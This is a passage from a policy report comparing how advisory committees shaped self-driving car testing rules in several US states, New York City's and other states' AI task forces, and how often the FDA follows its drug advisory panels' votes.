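- a written statement that the car can reach a safe state if its system fails, can obey traffic laws, and meets federal standards and the state's registration and insurance requirements.

If a company doesn't file the required documents, the transport department can order it to stop. The section doesn't provide for expert review of the documents, and it doesn't require them for cars with an operator, like Uber's in Tempe. Arizona's main law on operating these vehicles therefore includes neither of the Board's recommendations.

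A second advisory body seems to have made little difference to that law. In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of an Institute of Automated Mobility, led by representatives of the state's commerce and transport agencies and its universities, to do research and help develop policy recommendations. The institute may have influenced details of the 2021 law, but much of the law comes from an order that Ducey had signed seven months before the institute existed.

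Arizona's officials have since become more interested in data. *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025), a presentation by a manager at the transport department, includes among its lessons that "metrics for data collection are vital". Its future plans include reports from first responders and the "possible codification of reporting requirements". Ten years after the first order, the state was still considering whether to put such requirements into law. It did have some crash data, because a federal order issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, and the presentation cites the results. But those reports cover past crashes, not how a company plans to keep its operators alert.

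### Pennsylvania's voluntary permit

Pennsylvania set up its Autonomous Vehicle Policy Task Force in June 2016, two months before the Arizona committee first met. Its members came from federal, state and local government, the police, technology companies, manufacturers, universities, and motorists' and truckers' groups. For two years it produced no testing guidance, even though Uber was testing in Pittsburgh.

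The guidance came in July 2018, four months after the crash. Members of the task force told the NTSB that the crash and the way Uber had run its tests "significantly influenced" the guidance, and its contents are consistent with that. Companies had to explain how they would prevent distraction and fatigue and how they trained operators to notice hazards. For tests on roads with speed limits above 25 miles an hour, a company needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single operator. In Tempe, Uber had used one operator on a 45-mile-an-hour road. The speed limit matters because a car at 25 miles an hour has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45.

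It is still hard to establish how much the task force influenced the rules. The transport department used its work, but department staff could have read the same news and written similar rules themselves. A draft from before March 2018 would show how much the crash changed, and an internal draft by department staff would help show what the other members added. Without these drafts, the best evidence for the committee is the comparison with Arizona. Pennsylvania, which had an active committee, tightened its requirements for tests with an operator. Arizona did not, although the crash happened there, and its committee had stopped meeting. The two states also differed in their politics and existing law, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

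The transport department could not require a permit under its guidance, but all six companies testing in the state applied for one. Officials told the Board that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. The review seems to have been more than a formality, since the department asked all six for more documents or clarification before approving them. That is direct evidence of technical capacity, because someone read the applications closely enough to find gaps. One weakness was that a company could submit its federal self-assessment in place of the state's safety plan, and two did.

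By late 2019 every company testing in Pennsylvania had two operators in each car, but the state's guidance may not have been the reason. Uber used two even though it was driving at no more than 25 miles an hour, where the state did not ask for a second operator. It had adopted the two-operator policy after its internal and external reviews of the crash.

Voluntary permits may work only in conditions like these, where a few well-known companies wanted official approval soon after a widely reported death. Pennsylvania's vehicle code also required a driver in the car. The NTSB thought other states might need to make applications mandatory. Pennsylvania eventually did so itself with Act 130 of 2022, which allowed cars with no driver only for companies with a certificate from the transport department. The act also provided for an advisory committee, so the state kept a source of advice when it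 stopped relying on companies to volunteer.

The differences were clearest in late 2019, when the Board compared what each state asked of a company testing with an operator in the car:

| State | Who worked on the rules | What the company submitted | Could the state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Governor's office, with a committee that last met in October 2016 | Nothing | There was no permit to refuse |
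| Pennsylvania | Transport department, with a mixed task force | A safety plan or federal self-assessment, voluntarily | It could refuse the permit but not the test |
| California | Motor vehicle department, under a state law | A mandatory permit application | Yes |

### California's enforcement powers

California's legislature told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to regulate self-driving cars, and the department issued its first testing rules in 2014. A company needs a permit to test. To test with an operator, it must train that person, test the car in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and report each year how often the self-driving system disengaged. Testing without an operator requires more, including continuous remote monitoring.

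These rules did not drive the industry away. By January 2019 the department had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, according to the NTSB. This counts against the Arizona committee's view that such laws stifled innovation, though many of the companies were based in California and might have accepted strict rules to stay near home. At least one company did leave over the rules for a time. In December 2016 the department revoked the registrations of Uber cars that were testing in San Francisco without a permit, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which had fewer safeguards.

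The power to demand data does not guarantee useful data. The Board cites critics who argue that disengagement reports reward the wrong behaviour. A company can improve its figures by letting the software keep control in riskier situations, while a cautious company that hands control back to the driver early looks worse. Even a department with full enforcement powers could use good outside advice on the technical problem of choosing a better measure.

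The department showed its power in November 2026. Weaver (2026), in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, reported that California regulators had intervened after two traffic incidents involving Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several states. *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service in Phoenix and Other Markets* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the department banned the taxis from state highways, citing repeated intrusions into active construction zones and an incident involving Highway Patrol vehicles. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides elsewhere too, including in Phoenix. The California order thus affected freeway service in Arizona, where the state statute mainly requires driverless operators to submit paperwork.

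Binding rules also attract opposition more often than advice does. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the department over its new regulations. A lawsuit can delay a rule, but it can also make the department defend its reasoning in court.

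### Virginia's work group

Virginia has no law specifically about testing or operating self-driving vehicles. In 2025 its legislature created a work group of three senators, five delegates, and officials from the state police, the transport department and the Department of Motor Vehicles, who serve because of the posts they hold. On August 28, 2026, the group voted to recommend a phased pilot programme, supervised by the Department of Motor Vehicles, for commercial services such as taxis, deliveries and heavy trucks, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026).

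The arrangement avoids two of Arizona's problems. The group had to produce a final report, with any draft legislation, by November 1, and its published minutes record the vote. The group also recommended making an agency responsible for supervision before the companies begin commercial service. Waymo has already been mapping roads in northern Virginia with human drivers at the wheel.

The group's membership had gaps. Arlington County, which expects many of these vehicles, had no seat, although its staff watched the meetings. A study presented to the group found that job losses were among interviewees' main concerns, and one delegate complained that the vote did not address "the workers component". The proposal would give new authority to a department that had an official in the group, so any support from that department is weak evidence for the proposal.

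For the pilot to supply the technical capacity that Arizona lacked, the department would need staff who can evaluate a safety plan, the right to see one before each phase, and the right to refuse permission to continue. Legislators can grant both rights by statute, but they also have to fund the staff. The General Assembly convenes on January 13, 2027. If it passes a similar pilot, the recommendation will be easy to trace into law, but its influence will be harder to judge because the eight legislators who sat on the group can also vote on the bill.

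## Access to information: city and state AI task forces

Arizona's committee never asked companies for data about their tests. New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force asked its own city government which algorithms agencies were using, but for almost a year the city did not name any.

Access to information is a committee's ability to examine the systems, data and incidents it has to advise on. Experts without it can still write sensible principles, but most of these would rely on what they knew before the committee first met.

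Since May 2018, New York City's child welfare agency has used a model to choose which investigations get an extra quality review. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them this review, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next two years, and reviewers take the highest-ranked cases.

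An adviser who knows only that the agency has such a model can recommend testing it for bias. Reading the description lets the adviser recommend which errors to focus on. The model learned from records of past investigations, so it may rank some families highly because people report families like them more often. But a high score leads only to an extra check on how the agency is handling the case, and neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score. A false alarm therefore mostly wastes staff time, while a miss leaves a child in danger without the extra check, so testers should focus on cases that the model ranks too low. If the agency used the same scores to decide which children to take from their parents, false alarms would be far more serious and the advice would have to change.

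A government can give a committee this kind of information in four main ways:

- **Public inventory.** Agencies publish a list of their systems, with the purpose of each and the data it uses. Outsiders can check the list, but the agencies decide what belongs on it.
- **Duty to answer.** A law requires agencies to reply to the committee's questions. This helps only if the members know what to ask and someone will act when an agency stays silent.
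- **Confidential briefings.** Members see sensitive details and promise not to disclose them. Briefings suit police systems and trade secrets, but the members cannot publish the evidence behind their advice.
- **Subpoena.** A legal order compels someone to hand over documents or testify. An advisory committee would have to rely on a legislature or prosecutor to use one.

### How a disclosure bill became a task force

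In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, proposed a bill that would require agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The bill led to the city's task force, though it did not originally include one. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), city officials at a hearing that October doubted that agencies could comply and warned that publication would create security risks and let people game the systems.

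A later draft dropped the source code requirement but would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose, and either publish a plan for releasing technical details or explain why the city could not release them. It also added a task force to study the subject. On December 7 the sponsors removed all the disclosure duties and kept the task force. The council passed that version 47–0 four days later, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

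The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six matters, including how the city could detect discrimination by its systems and how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision. The city did not have to follow them. The law also protected proprietary information and any information whose disclosure might interfere with law enforcement. The chair could keep members out of meetings on such material, and the law gave members no right to see any system.

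### A year without an example

In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) listed 17 members and three chairs, all volunteers. Eleven members came from outside city government, among them computer scientists, civil rights lawyers and the head of a technology industry group. The other six worked for city agencies, including those responsible for policing, education and child welfare. All three chairs were city officials. Outsiders held most of the seats, but officials ran the meetings and controlled the information.

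Members spent much of the first year debating what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition covered any computerized algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions", which could include a spreadsheet that adds a column of figures. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that no agency could exclude a harmful tool. Others thought a list that included every spreadsheet would be useless. Real examples would have helped them judge how serious each risk was.

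Two task force members told the New York City Council in April 2019 that the city had not identified "even a single system" despite numerous requests (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). The day before the hearing, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples, but it gave no date. The members had also designed "ADS Cards", forms on which an agency would describe a system in detail, but the city had made them abandon the forms at the start of the year without clearly explaining why. At the same hearing, according to Richardson, the chairs admitted that the task force had reviewed no city system and said the city did not plan to produce a list.

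The city cited privacy and security, which are good reasons to withhold some source code or the details of a police investigation but weak reasons to withhold the name and purpose of every system. The city itself now publishes the names, purposes and data sources of dozens of tools, including three used by the police. That inventory was easier to compile because the definition was narrower. Even so, the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published a chart of known city systems within a week of the hearing, using news reports and public documents.

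The child welfare model is a notable omission because the agency was using it during the whole period in which the city named no relevant systems. The agency first used the model in the month that de Blasio appointed the task force, and its deputy commissioner for policy and planning was a member. Having an official on a mixed committee does not give the other members access to what that official's agency knows.

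Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to amend the law so that task force members had legal authority to request them. Haven and Selbst (2019) also asked the council, in *Open Algorithms Law*, to ensure that members saw details of systems in use. The council did not amend the law. The task force eventually agreed on a procedure for legal review and looked at four examples from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, but none from the child welfare agency.

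### What the members could agree on

The final report, published in November 2019, contains eight recommendations divided into 27 numbered parts. The main one was to create a central office, which the report calls an "Organizational Structure", to write guidelines for agencies. The task force left most of the hard questions to this proposed office, including which systems deserved priority, what agencies should report and how they should test for discrimination.

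The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force worked by consensus, and it acknowledged that this sometimes meant choosing a general recommendation over a specific one. Members disagreed about whether the new office should have enforcement powers, so the task force did not recommend them. Some members wanted a detailed list of facts that agencies would have to report about each system, but the task force gave only examples of what agencies might report. Consensus in effect gave a veto to officials whose agencies would have had to comply. A majority report with a published dissent would have shown the mayor and the council what the members from outside government wanted and who opposed it.

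The members published no such dissent. Richardson's report, which appeared two weeks after the official one, is often mistaken for one because it is titled a "shadow report". A coalition of outside groups wrote it before they had seen the official version, though one task force member, Meredith Whittaker, endorsed it. Its contributors were not neutral, since Whittaker had co-founded AI Now, where Richardson worked, and Richardson had testified on the original bill for the New York Civil Liberties Union. But the task force's own report supports their main complaint. It confirms that members disagreed about whether they needed to see real systems, and that they eventually saw four.

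The New York Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups behind the shadow report, complained in testimony to the council two months later that the official report gave New Yorkers little information about how the city actually used these systems (NYCLU 2020). This was foreseeable, because the people asked to report on the systems had not seen them.

### What the city later adopted

Five of the eight recommendations are specific enough to compare with what the city did:

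| Recommendation in 2019 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Create a central office to guide agencies | The mayor created an algorithms officer in 2019. The next administration cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to the technology office. |
| Have agencies report on their systems, and publish the reports | A local law made annual reporting compulsory. |
| Let the public comment on the city's guidelines and systems | The technology office held four library sessions in 2025 and changed its annual report in response. |
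| Help people question or challenge automated decisions | A 2025 law ordered a complaints process, to be run by a new office. |
| Assess systems for discrimination | A 2025 law ordered citywide standards for fairness testing. |

The other three, on phasing in the work, strengthening agencies' expertise and educating the public, are too general to mark as adopted or rejected. By a strict count, the city fully adopted two of the eight and later dismantled part of one.

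The creation of the algorithms officer post is weak evidence that the task force had influence. De Blasio signed the order creating the post on the day he released the report, so his staff must have prepared the order beforehand. It placed the officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations, whose director chaired the task force. According to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), City Hall said the officer would continue the task force's work, while Richardson called the post an effort "to seem like they did something". The post lasted about two years.

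The annual inventory has lasted longer. Council Member Peter Koo introduced the bill requiring it a week after the task force reported, and it became law in 2022. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) dates the start of agency reporting to about two years before that, so the law seems to have made an existing practice binding. The timing suggests that the report prompted the bill, but the council had already considered a public list in 2017.

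The clearest sign of the task force's influence may be the city's current definition of a reportable tool. Such a tool must use machine learning or a similar method, help make policy decisions, and materially affect the public's rights, benefits or safety. These conditions exclude ordinary spreadsheets and resemble factors that the task force had suggested for setting priorities. Early drafts of Koo's bill could show whether those suggestions shaped the definition.

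Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) describes New York as one of the few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use. Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from new tools and how much from better reporting. Each agency decides for itself whether a tool qualifies, and 39 of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025 reported none. According to Government Technology, the City Council has called compliance with the law inconsistent. An inspector with access to purchasing records could check whether those 39 agencies have nothing to report.

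A list also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what it contains. In 2023 the state comptroller's auditors found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). When they returned in August 2026, the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. It still lacked finished requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The task force had recommended a process for assessing bias almost seven years earlier.

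The council's latest attempt to regulate AI relies less on persuasion. In November 2025 it unanimously passed three bills known as the GUARD Act. According to the New York City Council (2025), they create an office to audit, monitor and regulate agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, set mandatory standards, and require the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before use. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) calls this at least the city's third attempt in six years. Before the vote, Darío Maestro, a lawyer at an advocacy group, warned that the bills did not specify what the standards should be or how audits should work.

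The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State found no sign that it existed. By then Richardson was advising City Hall on technology. A body with enforcement powers on paper has the same practical needs as an advisory committee, starting with staff.

### Texas: an inventory first

Texas gave its advisers a list of the automated decision systems in state government, the kind of list that New York withheld. House Bill 2060, passed in 2023, created an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council with seven members: a state senator, a state representative, the head of the state's technology department or a deputy, and four people chosen by the governor for their knowledge of ethics, AI, policing and constitutional rights. The law also required state agencies to submit inventories of the automated decision systems they were developing,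 using or buying. Agencies had to report each system's purpose, what data it used and whether anyone had tested it for bias.

The inventories were due in July 2024 and the council's report that December, so members had about five months to study them. They did not have to spend their first year finding out whether any systems existed. But they depended on agencies to describe their own systems honestly and completely, as New York does now. The law gave them no power to search for tools an agency had left out.

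The council expired in January 2025, and that year the legislature passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which bans certain harmful uses of AI. The Act created a second seven-member body, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. The new council may not adopt rules, issue binding guidance, interfere with or override a state agency, or use any power that the Act does not grant.

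The legislature gave the power to demand information to the state's attorney general, who can require a company under investigation to describe a system's purpose, training data and known limitations. This separates advice from enforcement, but the council that advises on AI policy may know less about particular systems than the lawyers who investigate complaints. The legislature could narrow this gap by requiring the attorney general to send the council regular summaries with the trade secrets removed.

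Representative Giovanni Capriglione, one of the first council's two chairs, wrote the 2025 Act, so the council's influence on it is hard to isolate. The influence of Virginia's work group is hard to isolate for the same reason.

### Vermont, Colorado and Washington State

Vermont created a mixed task force in 2018, the same year as New York's. Its final report, in January 2020, recommended a permanent commission on AI and a code of ethics, and advised against new AI-specific regulation for the time being. In 2022 the legislature set up a permanent advisory council and a division of AI within the state's technology agency. The division had to propose a code of ethics for the state government and keep an inventory of its automated systems. Two of the task force's main proposals became law in some form within about two years, although the permanent body was weaker than a regulator and the code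 applied only to the state government.

Colorado passed a binding law before it convened a task force. The law, enacted in May 2024, placed broad duties on companies that make or use AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A separate law that year created a task force of legislators, companies, consumer advocates and others to consider the effects. Its February 2025 report showed legislators how close members were to agreement on each proposed change, but members remained firmly divided on several of the most important ones. A bill to amend the law failed that May, and in August the legislature postponed the law before it had taken effect.

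In 2021 a Washington State Senate bill to set binding conditions on public agencies' use of automated decision systems did not pass. Instead, the legislature used the state budget to direct the chief information officer to convene a work group on how agencies should review such systems, and the group reported that December. In 2024 the legislature created a larger AI task force in the attorney general's office, with seats for legislators, technology companies, unions and civil liberties groups, and gave it until July 2026 to finish. The office supplied the staff, so the members did not have to run the project as volunteers. But serving on the task force does not give members the attorney general's powers to investigate.

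### Whether study replaced binding law

New York offers the strongest evidence that task forces take the place of binding rules. The 2017 draft bill included both a task force and a duty to publish a list, but the final bill kept only the task force. A law requiring a list came more than four years later. Washington's case is similar because its work group examined much the same subject as a bill that had just failed.

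Yet the order of events does not show that either task force caused the loss. The council never voted on the draft with the list, and Richardson attributes the change only to "legislative negotiations". City officials had opposed the original bill. If de Blasio had vetoed a compulsory list, the sponsors would have needed 34 of the council's 51 votes to override him, and the 47 votes for a task force alone do not show that they had 34 for the list. Vacca was also in his last term, which gave him a reason to accept a weak bill before he left. The task force might have replaced a stronger law or been all he could get. Private letters or vote counts from December 2017 could settle this by showing whether the list had 34 firm votes before anyone proposed dropping it.

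The evidence that study helps bring about binding law has the same weakness. Vermont, Texas and New York passed binding measures within about three years of a final report, and the measures in Vermont and New York matched some of the advice. But interest in AI grew rapidly over the same period, especially after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislatures without task forces passed AI laws too. Colorado shows that binding law can come before study, and that the study may then help opponents argue for delay. California's working group on frontier AI fits neither pattern neatly, since it came between a vetoed bill and an enacted one.

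A fairer test would start with the bills rather than the committees. A researcher could collect every binding AI bill that reached a state committee in, say, 2018 to 2023, record whether legislators offered a study as an alternative, and compare how many bills with and without that offer had become law, in any form, four years later. The comparison would be biased if legislators offer studies mainly for bills that are already unlikely to pass, so the researcher would have to match bills with similar early support.

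Legislators can sometimes combine a study with binding rules. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and the council passed it when the binding duties of the GUARD Act were already law. The 2017 draft would also have combined the two, and the task force would have had a list to read.

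## Agreement between advice and decisions: US drug regulation

It is much easier to tell whether the FDA followed its outside panels' advice than whether New York followed its task force's, which took judgments such as whether an algorithms officer amounted to the central office that members had asked for. An FDA panel votes yes or no on a named drug, the minutes record the vote, and the agency either approves the drug on a known date or doesn't. Researchers have compared hundreds of these votes with the decisions that followed, which makes drug regulation the best-measured case of advice that a government is free to reject.

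### How the panels differ from officials' committees

The drug panels are very different from Arizona's committee of state officials. *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, an advocacy group's article, describes a typical panel as about twelve medical experts from outside the federal government, mostly practising clinicians, plus one or more patient or consumer representatives and a non-voting industry representative. No FDA employees sit on the panel. The company and the agency's scientists present their analyses in public, and the FDA publishes a transcript.

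The panels also get narrower questions than most committees. In July 2026 the FDA asked one whether the company Capricor had "substantial evidence" that its cell therapy helped patients with heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The panel voted 9–3 that it did not (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). Companies must submit their trial data to get approval, so the FDA's enforcement powers give the panel the kind of evidence that New York's task force spent a year requesting. The FDA must also respond to the application whatever the panel advises, whereas a governor can ignore a committee's report.

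Officials' committees rarely have these advantages, so a high agreement rate at the FDA is no reason to expect one elsewhere. But the same problems in interpreting the rate apply to other committees, and they are worse for those that record no votes.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 voting meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against its panel 22 percent of the time. In three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the panel, typically declining to approve something the panel had backed. But it was also less likely to make new safety changes than its panels were to recommend them, so part of the pattern may be a reluctance to act rather than caution about products. Disagreement was more common when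 the panel was divided, but it was not associated with members' conflicts of interest, public testimony or media coverage.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings of drug panels from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 (88 percent) of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision. On first approvals, it approved 142 of the 147 drugs that panels supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed, so it was more permissive than its panel in 20 of the 25 disagreements, the reverse of the earlier finding.

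The main reason is how long each team waited before checking the outcome. Zhang and colleagues stopped after a year. Daval and colleagues checked after a year and again in November 2022, and their two sets of results for first approvals point in opposite directions:

| Panel's vote | Approved within a year | Not approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 | Not approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
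| For approval | 127 | 22 | 142 | 5 |
| Against approval | 8 | 58 | 20 | 40 |

The later figures leave out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its panel in 22 disagreements and more permissive in eight, a split very close to the one Zhang and colleagues found. A rejection is often temporary because the company can run another trial or revise its application, while an approved drug usually stays approved. A later approval removes a disagreement if the panel supported the drug and creates one if the panel opposed it.

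At least 12 of the 20 approvals after negative votes came more than a year after the vote. By then the company may have had evidence the panel never saw, so the FDA probably wasn't overruling its advisers in many of these cases. One panel voted to defer a decision on a new use of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, until trial results were available. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. A simple tally would count this as an approval against the panel's vote, although the agency did roughly what the panel had asked. But the FDA approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results their panels wanted to see were available.

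The one-year figures are therefore the better guide to whether the FDA accepted the advice it got, which matters for a well-known criticism of the agency. Genevieve Kanter, who studies public policy at the University of Southern California, wrote in a commentary that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs" (Craven 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). Kanter inferred this because the agency had followed 97 percent of positive votes by 2022 but only 67 percent of negative ones. After one year, it had followed similar shares of both, 85 percent of positive votes and 88 percent of negative ones.

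### Agreement beyond chance

A panel and an agency that both approve most drugs will often agree even if neither pays any attention to the other. In the one-year figures, the panels supported 149 of 215 drugs (69 percent) and the FDA approved 135 (63 percent). Suppose the FDA had chosen its 135 drugs by lottery:

- Both would have said yes to about 0.69 × 0.63, or 44 percent of the drugs.
- Both would have said no to about 0.31 × 0.37, or 11 percent.
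- They would have agreed on about 55 percent by chance.

The actual agreement was 185 of 215, or 86 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the two achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.860 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) ≈ 0.69

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. A kappa of 0.69 is high, though less striking than 86 percent agreement sounds. With the November 2022 figures, agreement rises to 88 percent but kappa falls to about 0.68, because the FDA had by then approved so many drugs that chance alone would produce 62 percent agreement.

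### Persuasion, prediction or arrangement

The kappa score rules out coincidence as the reason for the high agreement, but it doesn't show whether the votes changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the panels may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA may organize meetings in a way that favours the decision it wants.

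Prediction could account for all of the agreement, even if the panel had no influence on the FDA. Suppose that 69 percent of drugs deserve approval, and that the panel and the FDA's staff each judge 92.5 percent of drugs correctly without knowing the other's opinion. They would agree on 86 percent of drugs, with a kappa of 0.69, the same figures as in the real data. The example is invented, but both sides do read the same trials, and good readers of the same evidence should usually reach the same conclusion.

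FDA staff may also persuade the panel. FDA scientists expressed doubts about Capricor's data before the 9–3 vote, and the agency had rejected the therapy a year earlier. A second rejection would match the panel's vote and raise the agreement rate, but it would not be evidence that the panel influenced the agency.

Cases in which the panel and the staff disagree are more informative. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, the day after the Capricor vote, another panel supported a Replimune drug that the FDA had rejected twice and that its scientists still had concerns about. A researcher could collect such cases and check whether the final decisions followed the panels or the staff. A decision can also go against both, as in 2016, when the director of the FDA's drug centre approved eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite a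 negative panel vote and the objections of the director's own scientific reviewers.

Hardly any studies have tried to measure the influence of panel votes directly. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found 15 studies of what affects approvals apart from the trial results. Only one, by Lavertu and Weimer, was designed to estimate that influence rather than count how often the FDA agreed with its panels. Using decisions from 1997 to 2006, they found that a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and faster, after adjusting for factors such as a drug's novelty and the presence of interest groups. This is the best evidence that panels persuade the FDA, but strong trial results could explain both the yes votes and the approvals, and Forrest and colleagues note that few of the 15 studies took the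 clinical evidence into account.

The FDA can also influence a panel's vote through its choice of questions and members. A panel may vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks or on whether approval should wait for another trial, and a member with the same doubts might vote differently on each question. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of the questions varied substantially between meetings. They also counted a vote as positive if the panel supported approval for any use, so a positive vote can hide disagreement about which patients should get the drug.

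*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members, chosen for a particular meeting because of their expertise. The FDA's actions matched the majority view of the temporary members at 88 percent of meetings and that of the permanent members at 81 percent. If the FDA were choosing sympathetic experts, its actions would match the temporary members' views more often, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

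### Which drugs reach a panel

The weakest point in the evidence is that the FDA mostly decides for itself which drugs to send to a panel. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that only 114 of the 482 new drugs approved from 2010 to 2021 had gone to a panel first. The share fell from over half in 2010 and 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021.

Even modest selection of which drugs go to panels can raise the agreement rate. Suppose an agency ignores its panels' advice but would agree with them on 80 of every 100 drugs anyway. If it foresees ten of the 20 disagreements and doesn't refer those drugs, it agrees with the panels on 80 of the remaining 90, or 89 percent. The panels look more influential, although the agency has only avoided some of their criticism. Forrest and colleagues warn that the published agreement rates may partly reflect this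 kind of selection.

Selection could also have the opposite effect, making the 86 percent agreement rate more impressive. Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA tended to consult panels when a drug was new, the political stakes were high or its own staff lacked capacity. If panels mostly see difficult cases, the staff are more likely to have been undecided. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing how panels would have voted on the drugs they never saw.

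The FDA can also make a decision without asking a panel the same question again. Of 325 meetings with a vote on a regulatory question, only eight revisited a question from an earlier meeting. In six of those cases the panel changed its vote from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. The FDA did not consult its vaccine panel again after the panel declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and it authorized that dose a few months later.

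### Fewer meetings, for disputed reasons

Drug panels met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, so the decline began long before the second Trump administration. Holding fewer meetings then became official policy for a time. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Tidmarsh called the meetings "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA" and preferred to consult panels on general questions, such as how to measure improvement in a disease. He also thought the meetings were redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its rejection letters.

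The proposal to use panels for general questions has some merit, since one good answer about measurement could improve many decisions. The argument about letters is weaker. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that a letter explains a decision after the agency has made it, while a meeting allows comment beforehand. A rejection letter also does not explain why the FDA approved a drug.

Officials have also complained about cost, delay and members' conflicts of interest. An anonymous official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, says that panelists "do not do their homework". A health department spokesman said that companies, too, found the meetings expensive and slow, though some companies still wanted them. Sydnexis, the developer of a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing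 for a meeting at the FDA's request before the agency cancelled the meeting and then rejected the drug.

Practical problems probably also contributed. In April 2025, the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings, and the drug centre had five directors that year. According to agency officials, the first two supported the panels, Tidmarsh opposed them, his successor Richard Pazdur favoured them, and the next director was sceptical.

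Published counts of the meetings differ widely, mainly because they cover different things. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports one set of counts from the investment bank Jefferies.

| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Days of meetings | 41 | 15 |
| Lawrence | Meetings of all FDA panels | 38 | 14 |
| Worst Pills, Best Pills | Meetings of all FDA panels | 38 | 11 by November 6, with two more scheduled |
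| KFF Health News | Meetings from January 20 to September | 22 | 7 |
| Jefferies | Apparently, votes on individual drugs | 12 (average for 2021–2024) | 7 |

The first three counts are consistent, because some meetings last more than a day and the third count stops in November. The two counts of seven match only by coincidence. Jefferies seems to count each drug separately, so it would count a May session where cancer advisers discussed four applications as four. The number of meetings fell sharply on all of these measures.

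Jefferies also found that the FDA went against three of the seven votes in 2025. It approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and rejected SI-6603 after a positive one. The disagreement rate was 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024, but seven votes are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate had stayed at 16 percent, three or more disagreements in seven votes would still occur about 9 percent of the time.

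After July 2025 the FDA held no panels on drug applications for nine months. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* notes that the FDA's vaccine advisers met twice in that period to discuss which strains to include in seasonal vaccines. The gap ended on April 30, 2026, with a meeting on two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. The FDA announced that meeting hours after the anonymous official had criticized the panels, according to Citeline's *US Advisory Committees*.

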